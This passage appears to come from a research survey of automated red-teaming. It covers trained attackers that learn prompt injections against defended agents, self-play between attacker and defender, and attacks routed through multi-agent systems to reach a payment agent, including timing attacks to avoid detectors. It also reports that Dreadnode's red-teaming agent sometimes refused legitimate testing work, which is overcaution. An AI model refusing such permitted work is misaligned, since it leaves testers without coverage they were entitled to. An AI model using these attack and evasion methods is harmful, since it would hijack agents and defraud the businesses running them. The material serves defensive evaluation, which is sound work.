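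False successes end the search early, and an attacker may learn to produce them. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker to make a model output a chosen phrase, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating the phrase many times. This worked because the model tended to repeat text, and it revealed nothing useful about the defence, so they checked their reported attacks by hand. In Jain and colleagues' 945 battles, excluding approvals of code that seemed to have been repaired reduces the number of successes from 108 to 97, although this may also exclude some real ones.

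### Cost and automated red-team exercises

Searching for attacks on a single small model takes little time or money. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR took 34 seconds and less than $0.03 on average to find a jailbreak for the open model Vicuna. Longer campaigns against stronger models take more time and computation. Jain and colleagues estimate that their 945 battles needed about 26,000 model calls and 110 million tokens, with each battle averaging roughly 116,000 tokens and 6.6 minutes. The attacker processes its growing history again every round, so doubling the number of rounds more than doubles the number of tokens.

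Each attempt takes more computation when the target is a system of agents, because the test has to run the whole task. In the purchasing system, 250 attempts that reach the payment agent would take at least 1,000 model calls by the four agents, not counting calls by the attacker and the scorer. He et al. consider such searches useful for testing but think they take too much computation to generate thousands of training examples.

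Agents can also automate some of the work of running a test. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports on one from the security firm Dreadnode. An operator describes a goal in plain language, and the agent selects attack methods, runs them, has a language model score the results and writes up the findings. One operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The attacks covered 68 goals and had an ASR of 85%. The ASR for Crescendo was 100%.

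Llama Scout is a mid-size open model from April 2025, so its high attack success rate is weak evidence about current frontier models. The goals concerned harmful and biased content, which is a different problem from getting a group of agents to misuse its tools. The three hours covered only a small part of the available attacks, and a full assessment takes days. Kimi 2.5 both wrote and judged the attacks, so it may have overestimated how often they succeeded.

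Dreadnode chose Kimi 2.5 because more strictly trained models refused to assemble some of the tests. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the paper on the agent, told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refused legitimate red-teaming work because the operator's goal looked harmful. Such refusals can remove a whole category of attacks from the test, including attacks that would have succeeded. Dreadnode hasn't formally compared the agent with expert human testers, and Dheekonda says skilled people are still better at long-term planning and at social engineering that depends heavily on context.

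## Training attackers, alone and against learning defenders

A search leaves the attacker model's weights unchanged, so the model is no better at attacking after a thousand campaigns than before the first, unless someone gives it records of earlier ones. Training updates the weights, so the model retains what it learned. An attacker trained on a few hundred tasks can write a page for a task it has never seen, and its first attempt may work.

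### From results to a lasting policy

In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model, called the policy, for its actions and makes the better-rewarded actions more likely next time. *Learning to Inject* (2026) formulates prompt injection as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the attacker's goal, the user's task and the text written so far. Each action chooses the next token and adds it to the text. The program gives a reward only after it has shown the finished text to the target agent and observed what the agent did.

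The reward in *Learning to Inject* depends on whether the agent carried out the attacker's task and whether it finished the user's. The attacker needs more access to observe the second outcome. For example, a dishonest supplier can see an order arrive, but it can't see whether the employee's request went through as intended unless it is practising on its own copy of the system.

Many trained attackers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attacks on the same task. The policy writes K attacks, and attack i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its advantage is

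Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. The update makes the tokens of attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those of the others less likely. A cap limits how far a single update can move the policy.

Suppose the attacker writes four product pages and only the third wins an order. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 · 0.25²) / 4) ≈ 0.433. The third page gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes the policy slightly more likely to write pages like the third, for this task and similar ones. If two pages had won, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a rare success counts for more than a common one.

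If all four pages fail, every reward equals the average, all the advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing.

### When almost every attempt fails

A strong defence makes the reward sparse. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, a group of four contains at least one success only 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9% of the time, so about 96 groups in 100 give the attacker nothing to learn from. This also misleads the tester, because an attacker that never starts learning makes the defence look strong.

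In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) describe how training fails in this situation through what they call entropy collapse. The policy copies the wording of its few successes, its texts become more and more alike, and it stops exploring before it has found anything that works widely. To counter this, they add a bonus for varied text, which applies when variety falls below a limit and is larger while few attacks succeed. They also multiply the advantage of successful attacks while successes are rare. For example, with a maximum factor of 5 and a threshold of 0.5, the advantage of the one winning page in four would triple from +1.73 to +5.2.

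Yin and colleagues tested the method on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model that its developers had trained to ignore injections. The table shows the share of single attempts that succeeded, averaged over 13 sets of tasks.

| Attacker | ASR@1 |
|---|---|
| Best fixed templates | 7% |
| TAP (search) | 11% |
| PAIR (search) | 16% |
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| GRPO with extra weight for successes only | 9% |
| GRPO with the variety bonus only | 57% |
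| PISmith (both) | 87% |

A tester who had trained an attacker with plain GRPO would have reported an attack success rate of 5% and might have concluded that the defence was nearly unbreakable. The PISmith attacker trained on only 100 examples from one of the 13 sets, so most of its success came on kinds of task it had not trained on.

An earlier method, RL-Hammer, deals with sparse rewards differently. It trains the attacker against two models at once, the defended target and an easier one. In the version used by *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), success against the target counts three times as much as success against the easy model, so a text that beats only the easy model earns a quarter of the full reward. The policy can therefore still learn from a group in which every attack fails against the target. However, attacks that work on an undefended model may not work on a defended one.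 RL-Hammer reached 48% in the same test on Meta-SecAlign-8B.

Training an attacker on a wider range of tasks also makes it more effective. On AgentDojo, where an attack must get the agent to use the right tool with valid details, PISmith succeeded against the small model GPT-5-nano in 24% of single attempts. This rate rose to 52% when Yin and colleagues added tasks from a second benchmark to the training. A low ASR from a trained attacker may therefore reflect its training more than the strength of the defence.

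Training takes far more attempts than a search. In *Heads of Security* (2026), each RL-Hammer attacker trains for 1,240 steps with 80 attempts per step, or 99,200 attempts. A supplier could make these attempts on a copy of the system and then publish a single page, so the purchasing company would not see a series of failed offers. Such an attacker adapts only during training, unless it keeps updating on results from the live system, as some trained attackers do.

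### More successful attacks, weaker training data

Developers also collect the attacks that worked for a trained attacker and retrain the agent to resist them. In *PIPETTE*, He and colleagues tested whether an attacker that succeeds more often supplies better training material.

He and colleagues ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 training tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then retrained one copy of the model on each collection with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested both copies against three attacks not used in the training: one static attack, TAP and an evolutionary search. In 40 tasks from another benchmark, the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the model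 trained on PISmith's collection 19 times and the one trained on RL-Hammer's 11 times.

The 40 tasks were unusually hard for the defender. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* explains that He and colleagues chose tasks in which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected model. The rates of 47.5% and 27.5% therefore do not estimate how often the agent would fail in ordinary use.

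The sample is also too small to show that the larger collection was worse. If we treat the two results as independent, chance alone would produce a gap of eight or more cases out of 40 about one time in ten. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and with a second retraining method, in which the model imitates correct behaviour. Those three comparisons showed gaps of only one or two cases, and one of them favoured PISmith. It is safer to conclude that breaking twice as many training tasks brought no visible gain in robustness, which is still surprising.

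He and colleagues suspect that the attackers repeated themselves. Once a policy finds one technique that gets the agent to abandon the user's task, it can earn full reward by using that technique everywhere. RL-Hammer and PISmith are both supposed to encourage variety, but they measure it in the wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker satisfied the requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith reduces its bonus for variety once enough attacks succeed, and by then the policy has found a technique it can repeat. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings of one technique may remain vulnerable to others.

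### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE therefore tries to measure variety in the technique. A language model reads each successful attack and explains, without the details of the task, how it redirected the agent. A statistical method then breaks the explanations down into a small set of recurring techniques, called a dictionary. When a new attack arrives, another language model rates how fully the dictionary explains it, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With this rating written as ES, the extra reward is

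r_cov = Φ · (1 − ES),

where Φ is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. A successful attack that the dictionary explains almost completely (ES = 0.9) earns 0.1, while one with a mostly unfamiliar technique (ES = 0.2) earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is, so the policy can't collect the reward with nonsense. The program rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals and keeps the old techniques in it. Without them, the attacker could drop a technique, wait for the dictionary to lose it, and then earn the reward for it again.

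The next table gives the number of hijacked tasks, out of 40, under the most successful of the three attacks.

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

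PIPETTE's collection gave the best result in all four rows, which is better evidence than any single row. But PIPETTE's attacker also broke the most training tasks and collected the most attacks on both models, so the gain may not come only from variety. Imitation gave good figures, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed, from 40% before retraining to between 15% and 30% afterwards, depending on the collection.

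The direct evidence that the older attackers ran out of techniques comes from the same language-model rating. He et al. used it to measure how well each attacker's growing dictionary explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early steps, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. However, nobody has compared these ratings with human judgement, and PIPETTE's attacker had trained on the same kind of rating.

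As a defense, PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest content contains instructions and whether its planned action serves the user's request. With this training added, TAP and the evolutionary search succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks against three models. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the evolutionary search's success rate fell from 92.5% to 10%. Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before (65% against 62%), so the training did not make it too cautious to do them.

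These results are good, but the opponents were rather weak. A four-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks without information about how PIPETTE works, so the test was adaptive but not defence-aware. Even if no attack had succeeded on the 40 tasks, the true success rate could still be about 7%.

He and colleagues also ran their attacker only once, against the agent before retraining, so it could not find weaknesses that the retraining created. They doubt that a second round would be easy to start, because an attacker might succeed too rarely against the hardened agent to learn.

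### Letting both sides learn

One way around this problem is to train the attacker and the defender together, so that neither gets too far ahead. In the simplest version, the defender's aim is

max over π_D of min over π_A of E[R_D − R_A],

where π_D and π_A are the two policies, R_D and R_A their rewards, and E the average over many runs. For any given defender, the inner step finds the attacker that does it the most damage. The outer step chooses the defender that does best against its own worst attacker.

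*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats safety training as a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, the defender responds safely to anything the attacker writes. However, training may not reach an equilibrium, and the guarantee also depends on the model that judges safety, which may be wrong.

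The zero-sum assumption is also doubtful. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that attacker and defender have different goals and that each should pursue its own reward. For example, if the payment agent refuses every order, the thief gets no money and the employee gets no chairs, so both sides lose.

Training both sides can also go in circles. For example, the checker may have time to verify either the price claims or the delivery claims in an offer, while a dishonest supplier lies about one of them. If the checker verifies prices, the supplier learns to lie about delivery. The checker then switches to delivery, the supplier goes back to lying about prices, and the checker goes back to verifying them. Each of these four updates is an improvement against the current opponent, yet both sides end up where they started. The stable solution is for the checker to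 choose at random, which catches half the lies whatever the supplier does.

Neural networks make this worse because they can forget earlier training. While the checker trains only on lies about delivery, it may get worse at catching lies about prices.

A common remedy for both problems is to keep earlier versions of the attacker and train the checker against a mixture of old and new ones. A checker that verifies only one kind of claim then does badly against part of the mixture, so it can't improve by losing its ability to verify the others. A classical result in game theory supports this approach. If both players in a finite zero-sum game always choose the best response to the average of the other's past play, those averages approach an equilibrium. Language models can write so many different texts that the proof gives little assurance in practice, but it explains why past opponents matter.

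Published methods differ in how they train attackers and defenders together. *MAGIC* (2026) trains the attacker and defender in turn, freezing the attacker while the defender learns. In *Chasing Moving Targets*, a single model plays both roles. Its attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, presumably because an attack stops earning rewards once the defender learns to resist it. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains in stages and uses rewards that are more detailed than success or failure.

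### Evo-MARL, AdvEvo-MARL and AgentSafeEvo

Two of the best-known attempts to train agents this way use groups of three agents, while the most recent uses a single agent with tools.

*Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains three agents that work in a chain: one analyses a problem, one solves it and one verifies the answer. The attacker is a pool of prompts rather than a trained model. A program mutates and recombines the prompts and keeps those that succeed. During training, it inserts them into the replies of a randomly chosen agent and every agent after it, so the defenders practise under constant attack. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the ASR fell from 69% to 48% with 1.5-billion-parameter models, but only from 76% to 68% with 3-billion-parameter models. These tests used fixed prompts, and Pan and colleagues say that stable training with adaptive attackers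 is still an unsolved problem.

In a later system, *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the same researchers trained the attackers as well, and tested it on agents connected in a chain, a tree and a fully connected group. Rewarding agents only for a shared result creates a problem that single agents don't have. If the reader repeats a planted claim and the checker rejects it, the system's result is safe, so the reader would be rewarded for repeating the claim. *AdvEvo-MARL* therefore rewards each defender for its own reply as well as for the final answer. It computes an agent's advantage by comparing its reward with the average for its side.

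With this training, the ASR never exceeded 17.68% in the tested settings, while it reached 42.57% in a system of untrained agents. However, a separate agent that inspected all messages did better in some settings, including the trained agents' worst one, where it kept the ASR to 10.61%. Much of the damage also doesn't show in the final answers. In one fully connected test, only 6.73% of the final answers were harmful, but on average half of the agents behaved unsafely at some point. (Pan and colleagues write that this share stayed below 35%, which their own results contradict.) A later agent can correct an unsafe reply in a system that only answers questions, but in the purchasing system the payment agent may already have moved the money by then.

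AdvEvo-MARL also used only fixed attacks in its final tests. Its trained attackers were opponents for the agents during training. Under one type of attack, agents trained against these attackers had an ASR 12 percentage points lower than agents trained on fixed prompts. Under the other two types, the difference was small.

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker much more control. The attacker writes the whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool outputs. The defender is a single agent that uses these tools over several turns, and both sides start from Qwen3-8B. A larger model scores the defender +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for fulfilling the legitimate part of the request. The attacker's reward is the defender's average score with the sign reversed.

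Under this reward, an agent that safely refuses a legitimate order scores 0, and so does one that completes the order and also carries out the attack. The attacker therefore gets the same reward for making the agent refuse as for hijacking it.

GRPO also has trouble when the defender fails a task every time, because equal rewards within a group provide no training signal. Wang and colleagues therefore give more weight to tasks on which the defender's results vary. On Agent-SafetyBench, a set of safety tests, the ASR was 49% for the original model, 31% after training against a fixed attacker, 23% when the attacker learned as well, and 18% with the weighting added. On the prompt injections in AgentDojo, the learning attacker brought almost no benefit. Training against a fixed attacker reduced the ASR from 22.2% to 6.7%, and the full method reduced it to 6.2%.

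### Opponents the defender has not met

AgentSafeEvo also tested its attackers against its defenders on 100 starting points that neither had seen in training. Against the original defender, the ASR rose from 55.81% with the first attacker to 92.59% with the final one. The final defender cut the final attacker's ASR to 49.82%.

Later attackers did better against every defender, and later defenders did better against every attacker. There was no sign of the cycling described above, since no early attacker regained ground, as one should have if the defender had forgotten old attacks. The attacker's gains also carried over to models it had not trained against. Between the first attacker and the final one, the ASR rose from 43.7% to 80.7% against Llama-3.3-70B, and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5, a much stronger model from 2025.

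But 49.82% of the final attacks still worked on the defender that had trained against this attacker, so the final defender is probably far from an equilibrium. That rate is a poor measure of the risk to the purchasing company, because the attacker controls the request and the tools, which no supplier does.

The reduction from 92.59% to 49.82% also doesn't establish how the defender would do against a new attacker. The test used new starting points but kept the attacker from training. The two policies had shaped each other throughout training, and the attacker may have settled into a few techniques that this defender partly learned to resist. The main experiments don't test the final defender against a newly trained attacker or against humans. The fixed benchmarks contain unfamiliar attacks, but those attacks don't respond to the defence.

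A better test would freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it, preferably from a different model and with a different method. Researchers have tested other defences this way. *Heads of Security* trains new RL-Hammer attackers against defended models, tests them on 100 held-out goals and repeats the adaptive attacks five times to measure variation in the results. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* trains a separate attacker for each target and tracks the ASR during its training, which can show whether a defence holds or only delays the attacker.

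Meta-SecAlign-8B, which its developers trained on hand-designed injections, resisted most fixed templates but not PISmith, an attacker it had not trained against. Agents that have trained against a learning attacker may resist new attackers better, but testing them against the attackers they trained with can't establish this.

A newly trained attacker can also fail because it learned poorly, as plain GRPO did against the same model. Testers should therefore report how well the attacker learned. If it never succeeded against an undefended model, its failure against the defended one is not evidence that the defense works. *Heads of Security* reports the ASR during training for both the main target and the easy one, which makes such a failure visible.

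Human attackers would be a useful check because they don't share the trained attacker's habits. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, people succeeded even in the scenarios where the automated search had failed. Neither Evo-MARL nor AdvEvo-MARL reports a comparable test.

Companies that build agents also train attackers. He and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 post on hardening ChatGPT Atlas, its browser agent, as an example of using reinforcement learning to generate attacks for later training. A developer can do this more easily than most outsiders because it has the agent's weights, can observe the result of every attempt, and can make as many attempts as its computers allow. But the agent may then become robust mainly to the techniques that the company's attacker found.

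Help Net Security suggests that customers ask how varied the tested techniques were, how well the agent resists attackers who get hundreds of tries, and how well it still completes users' tasks after the hardening. Customers should also ask whether anyone trained a new attacker against the finished agent, and how many attempts that attacker had. They can't judge the agent's security from the number of successful attacks its developer has collected.

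## Attacks that choose their route through several agents

Most of the trained attackers described so far learn what to write. An attacker facing a system of several agents must also choose where to enter, how to get from there to an agent that can do damage, and when to act, which may mean waiting.

Some of these choices don't exist when attacking a single agent. In the debates of *MADBench*, text planted in the shared task reaches every agent at once, while a document planted in one agent's database first reaches only that agent. The delegation loop of Malla and Siby can't occur in a single-agent system because there is no other agent to delegate to.

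The attacker doesn't control the whole route, because the agents decide where a task goes next. This sometimes helps the attacker. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one agent refused a request and the orchestrator, which assigns the work, silently re-routed it. At other times, a task never reaches the agent that the attacker controls, so *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) computes success only over tasks that reached that agent.

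### Routing as a decision process

A Markov decision process is a standard model for choosing a series of actions under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The value of a state is the highest total reward the attacker can expect from there. If the number of attempts is limited, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

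V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′)], summed over s′.

Suppose a dishonest employee and an approved supplier want the purchasing company to order overpriced chairs. On the direct route, the employee asks the coordinator to pick the supplier. On the delegated route, the supplier plants text on its product page, and the reader agent passes it to the coordinator in its report.

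The employee doesn't know how the coordinator treats direct requests of this kind. The employee thinks there is a 50% chance that the coordinator is lax and each request works 60% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is strict and no request works. The direct route therefore has an estimated success rate of 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The delegated route works 20% of the time either way, so the employee tries the direct route first.

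If the request fails, Bayes' rule gives a new probability that the coordinator is lax:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29.

The estimate for the direct route falls to 0.29 × 0.6 ≈ 17%, below the 20% of the delegated route, so the employee switches. The state in this example is the employee's belief b together with the number k of attempts left. With a reward of 1 for an order, the Bellman equation becomes

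V_k(b) = max over r of [q_r(b) + (1 − q_r(b)) · V_{k−1}(b′)],

where q_r(b) is the estimated success rate of route r and b′ is the belief after a failure. Solving it for five attempts gives the plan in the last row.

| Plan for five attempts | Chance of at least one order |
|---|---|
| Direct five times | 49% |
| Delegated five times | 67% |
| Direct once, then delegated four times | 71% |

A tester who sent only direct requests would never measure more than 50%, even with an unlimited budget, because the coordinator is strict half the time.

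An attacker can do better by waiting when a failed attempt might get it blocked. Suppose the supplier now works alone, and each failed attempt has a 50% chance of getting it blocked. The planted text works 20% of the time on an ordinary request and 50% of the time on an urgent one, and a quarter of requests are urgent. Let V be the supplier's chance of eventual success if it leaves the current request alone. If it attacks an ordinary request instead, its chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × V, which is less than V whenever V is above one third. The supplier should therefore attack an ordinary request if only one more request is to come, when V is about 0.28, but wait if two more are to come, when V is about 0.37.

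If requests never run out, a supplier that attacks only urgent ones eventually succeeds 67% of the time, compared with 43% for one that attacks every request. A test program that attacks at every opportunity would therefore understate the risk from a supplier that waits for urgent requests.

### An attacker that profiles the system first

*ATLAS*, a 2026 paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies such a decision process to multi-agent systems. The name stands for Adaptive Topology-Level Attack Synthesis. The security firm Dreadnode, which developed the method, describes it in Dreadnode's *Multi-Agent Red Teaming* as a campaign with three repeated steps:

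1. Probe: the program estimates six properties of the system's defences, such as how strictly the agents guard their tools and how easily a request passes from one agent to another.
2. Route: it picks one of eight attack modes. Each mode combines a way of framing the request, an entry point and a number of messages. The entry point can be a request to the first agent, the output of a tool, or a message between two agents.
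3. Learn: it updates its estimates of which modes work against which defences. It does this partly with Hedge, an algorithm that gives each option a weight and shifts weight towards options that have done well.

If agents keep refusing direct requests, ATLAS gives more weight to messages between agents. When an agent agrees to a request but doesn't carry it out, ATLAS sends the request again as a message from one agent to another, so that an agent further along may run the tool.

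Dreadnode's *Attacking Multi-Agent Systems* illustrates the weakness with a company whose intake agent passes requests to a reconciliation agent, which delegates to a treasury agent that can transfer money. The treasury agent refuses direct requests to pay an unknown account, but makes the payment when another agent it trusts requests it.

The paper tested ATLAS on 25 objectives in four simulated workplaces, with four target models, and compared the results with those of TAP, Crescendo and GOAT. In GOAT, a language model chooses among known jailbreak techniques at each turn of a conversation.

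| Attack | ASR | Queries per objective |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 85.9% | 5.7 |
| GOAT | 82.5% | 10.7 |
| TAP | 75.3% | 9.3 |
| Crescendo | 63.1% | 10.7 |

The saving in queries is more convincing than the higher ASR. With only 100 combinations of objective and target, a lead of 3.4 percentage points over GOAT could easily be luck. The three older attacks also come from work on single models. If they could only reach the first agent, part of ATLAS's advantage comes from having more entry points, whether or not it chooses well among them.

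The paper counts an attack as successful only if a tool ran, so an agent agreeing to a transfer is not enough. Dreadnode's *Red Teaming an Agent* makes exceptions for goal hijacking and memory poisoning, where the agent's words can themselves be the attack. A company that runs the software today may therefore get results that don't match the paper's scoring.

In a separate comparison of ten models, the ASR was 62.9% for GPT-4.1 and 38.6% for GPT-4o-mini, while Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 99.3% of attacks. These figures are hard to reconcile with an average of 85.9% across four targets unless those targets were unusually weak or the comparison used different conditions. If Opus 4.6, with an ASR of 0.7%, had been one of four equally weighted targets, the average could not have exceeded (300 + 0.7) / 4 ≈ 75%, even if every attack on the other three had worked. With GPT-4o-mini in its place, the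 limit would have been just under 85%.

The 85.9% is therefore a poor estimate for a system built on a model like Opus 4.6. GPT-4.1 did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which the paper calls a "capability–security inversion." But Opus 4.6 is more capable than both and did far better, so capability alone can't explain the differences.

ATLAS adapts between attempts and within attempts that take several messages. It assumes a level of access that suits a company testing its own system. According to Dreadnode, the test program can insert text at any of the three entry points and receives a list of the tools that ran. A dishonest supplier can only influence what the reader's browser returns and never sees that list. To estimate the risk from suppliers, the company could restrict ATLAS to tool outputs and hide the tool calls from it, though the campaign would then need more than 5.7 queries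 per objective.

### Training a policy that can skip a round

*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, an attacker that controls some of the links between agents. It can read messages on those links and change them before they arrive, but it can't change the agents themselves. It watches the system for a long time, so it can spread an attack over several rounds.

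A language model, called the attack policy, first chooses an overall goal that suits the system's task. In each round, it receives the messages it has intercepted, the list of agents and their links, the goal, and its own earlier steps. It then either does nothing that round or chooses a target agent and plans how to change that agent's incoming message. A separate component rewrites the message.

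Yan and colleagues train this policy with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each point in the tree is a state of the multi-agent system after a series of attack steps, and each branch is a possible next step. The search repeats four operations:

1. Selection: starting at the root, it follows the branch with the highest score v + c · √(ln N / n), where v is the branch's average value so far, n the number of visits to it, N the number of visits to the point above, and c a constant.
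2. Expansion: the policy proposes several new steps from the point it reaches.
3. Rollout: the program applies a step once to a simulated system, and a second model, based on GPT-4o, estimates how much damage it did to the task.
4. Back-propagation: the program adds this estimate to the averages along the path.

The square root adds more to the scores of branches that the search has rarely tried. Yan and colleagues set c to 0.6. Suppose one branch averages 0.6 after 15 visits and another averages 0.5 after 5. Their scores are about 0.87 and 0.96, so the search tries the second branch next, despite its lower average.

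The finished tree can be used to compare steps that start from the same point. Suppose the attacker controls the link from the reader to the coordinator, and after one earlier change the search assigns a value of 0.9 to altering a delivery date and 0.1 to altering a price. The gap of 0.8 exceeds a threshold of 0.7, so the pair becomes a training example, with altering the date as the preferred step a and altering the price as the rejected step a′. The program discards pairs with smaller gaps because those gaps are more likely to be noise.

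The policy learns from these pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a pair of steps after the same history z, let

Δ = log [π(a | z) / π_ref(a | z)] − log [π(a′ | z) / π_ref(a′ | z)],

where π is the policy in training and π_ref a frozen copy of it. Training minimises −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strong the preference is. This makes the preferred step more likely relative to the rejected one. Afterwards the policy can choose steps without a new search. Yan and colleagues trained it for three rounds, each with 600 tasks and about 20,000 pairs.

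The table compares MAST with four existing attacks. In Debate-Attack, a malicious agent argues for a wrong answer. AutoInject inserts errors into messages. The two versions of AiTM intercept messages and replace them with persuasive ones from hand-written templates, one to cause a particular harmful result and the other to make the system refuse to work. The results are averages over six sets of tasks, in systems where all agents talk to each other (flat), speak in sequence (chain), or exchange messages only with those directly above or below them (hierarchy). The last column gives the average for all three types of system.

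| Attack | ASR, flat | ASR, chain | ASR, hierarchy | Passed the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate-Attack | 39% | 46% | 31% | 55% |
| AutoInject | 25% | 30% | 23% | 68% |
| AiTM, targeted | 67% | 74% | 61% | 36% |
| AiTM, denial of service | 69% | 73% | 66% | 21% |
| MAST | 80% | 83% | 85% | 74% |

MAST had the highest ASR in 16 of the 18 combinations of task and topology. Training raised its ASR on the multi-agent benchmark from 32% to 90%. The attacking model can also be small. Qwen3-8B reached 84.5% on that benchmark after the same training, compared with 63.7% for the much larger GPT-4o without it.

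The comparison favours MAST in one respect, because MAST chooses its own goal, which can be an easy one, and succeeds if that goal appears in the final output. Yan and colleagues attribute its lead on complex tasks partly to its freedom from fixed targets. For the purchasing company, a successful attack that changed the wording of an order would be much less serious than one that changed the account number.

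The ASR also seems to count attacks as successful even when they are detected. About a quarter of the checks raised an alarm, and the detector gets several chances to catch an attack that runs over several rounds. If each altered message had an independent 26% chance of raising an alarm, four altered messages would raise at least one alarm 70% of the time. A company that stopped the run at the first alarm would therefore see fewer successful attacks than the table shows.

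Skipping a round should reduce this risk, but it is unclear how much the policy learned about waiting. As Yan and colleagues describe it, the search values each step by the damage it does, which gives the policy little incentive to wait. They ran ablations, tests with one part of the method removed, but none removed the option to wait.

MAST adapts within a run, because each step depends on the messages the policy has just intercepted. Its weights change only in training, and the method carries no results from one live run to the next. An attacker could plausibly get the access MAST needs when agents from different firms exchange unprotected messages over a network. But if the purchasing company's four agents run on one server, anyone who can alter their messages has probably broken into the server and has simpler ways to steal money.

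### Reaching an inner agent from a web page

The attacker in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* has much less access. It can plant content where an exposed agent will read it, send requests through the system's public interface and see the final answers. Its method, TOMA (Topology-Aware Multi-Hop Attack), uses the topology mapped by the reconnaissance described earlier to plan a path from the exposed agent to one with dangerous tools. It also prepares the planted content for the agents along that path.

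The planning model gives every agent i a contamination level T_i between 0 (clean) and 1 (fully contaminated). In each round,

I_i(t) = (average of T_j(t − 1) over all agents j that send to i)^p,

T_i(t) = T_i(t − 1) + (1 − T_i(t − 1)) · I_i(t),

with p at or above 1, so that weak contamination spreads poorly. In the purchasing system, suppose the reader starts at 1, the others at 0, and p = 1.4. The coordinator receives messages from three agents, so its level after one round is (1/3)^1.4 ≈ 0.21. It rises to 0.38 after two rounds, while the payment agent, which receives messages only from the coordinator, goes from 0 to 0.12 and then to 0.35 in the third.

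The levels can never fall, so the model can't represent a checker that notices a planted claim and removes it. The model's predictions somewhat overestimated contamination in real runs but were mostly right about which agents would be affected more.

TOMA chooses a path by adding up the contamination levels along it, giving distant agents less weight. In one densely connected system, it chose a path through seven agents over the shortest one, which went through four. The sum tends to favour long paths because every extra agent adds to it, but each extra agent also makes the text more likely to be lost or noticed.

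In the main test, one inner agent could edit files and run commands but received messages only from other agents. The test covered three software frameworks, five topologies and three older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1). The ASR ranged from 40% to 78% and was generally higher for harmless diversions, such as inspecting an irrelevant file, than for destructive commands. Stars and trees were the easiest topologies to attack, probably because their central agents pass messages on with little loss.

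The researchers also replaced the planned path with the shortest one and then removed all knowledge of the topology, so the attack spread without guidance. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for harmless diversions with GPT-4o in Magentic-One, one of the frameworks.

| Topology | Planned path | Shortest path | No knowledge of the topology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 58% | 58% | 18% |
| Chain | 50% | 50% | 16% |
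| Ring | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| Star | 56% | 30% | 18% |
| Mesh | 48% | 30% | 16% |

In three topologies the shortest path works as well as the planned one, so most of the gain comes from knowing about the agents. This knowledge includes the agents' roles, which TOMA uses when it writes the planted content, so the last column doesn't show how much the attacker gains from knowing the path alone. In the purchasing system, path planning would add nothing, since the only route from the reader to the payment agent is through the coordinator.

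The paper motivates TOMA with two older attacks that succeeded in 37% to 77% of trials against single agents and never against the three multi-agent frameworks. This doesn't establish that multi-agent systems are safer, because an attack on a single agent only had to cause a wrong output or a click on a malicious pop-up, while an attack on a multi-agent system had to make it carry out a harmful action such as deleting a file.

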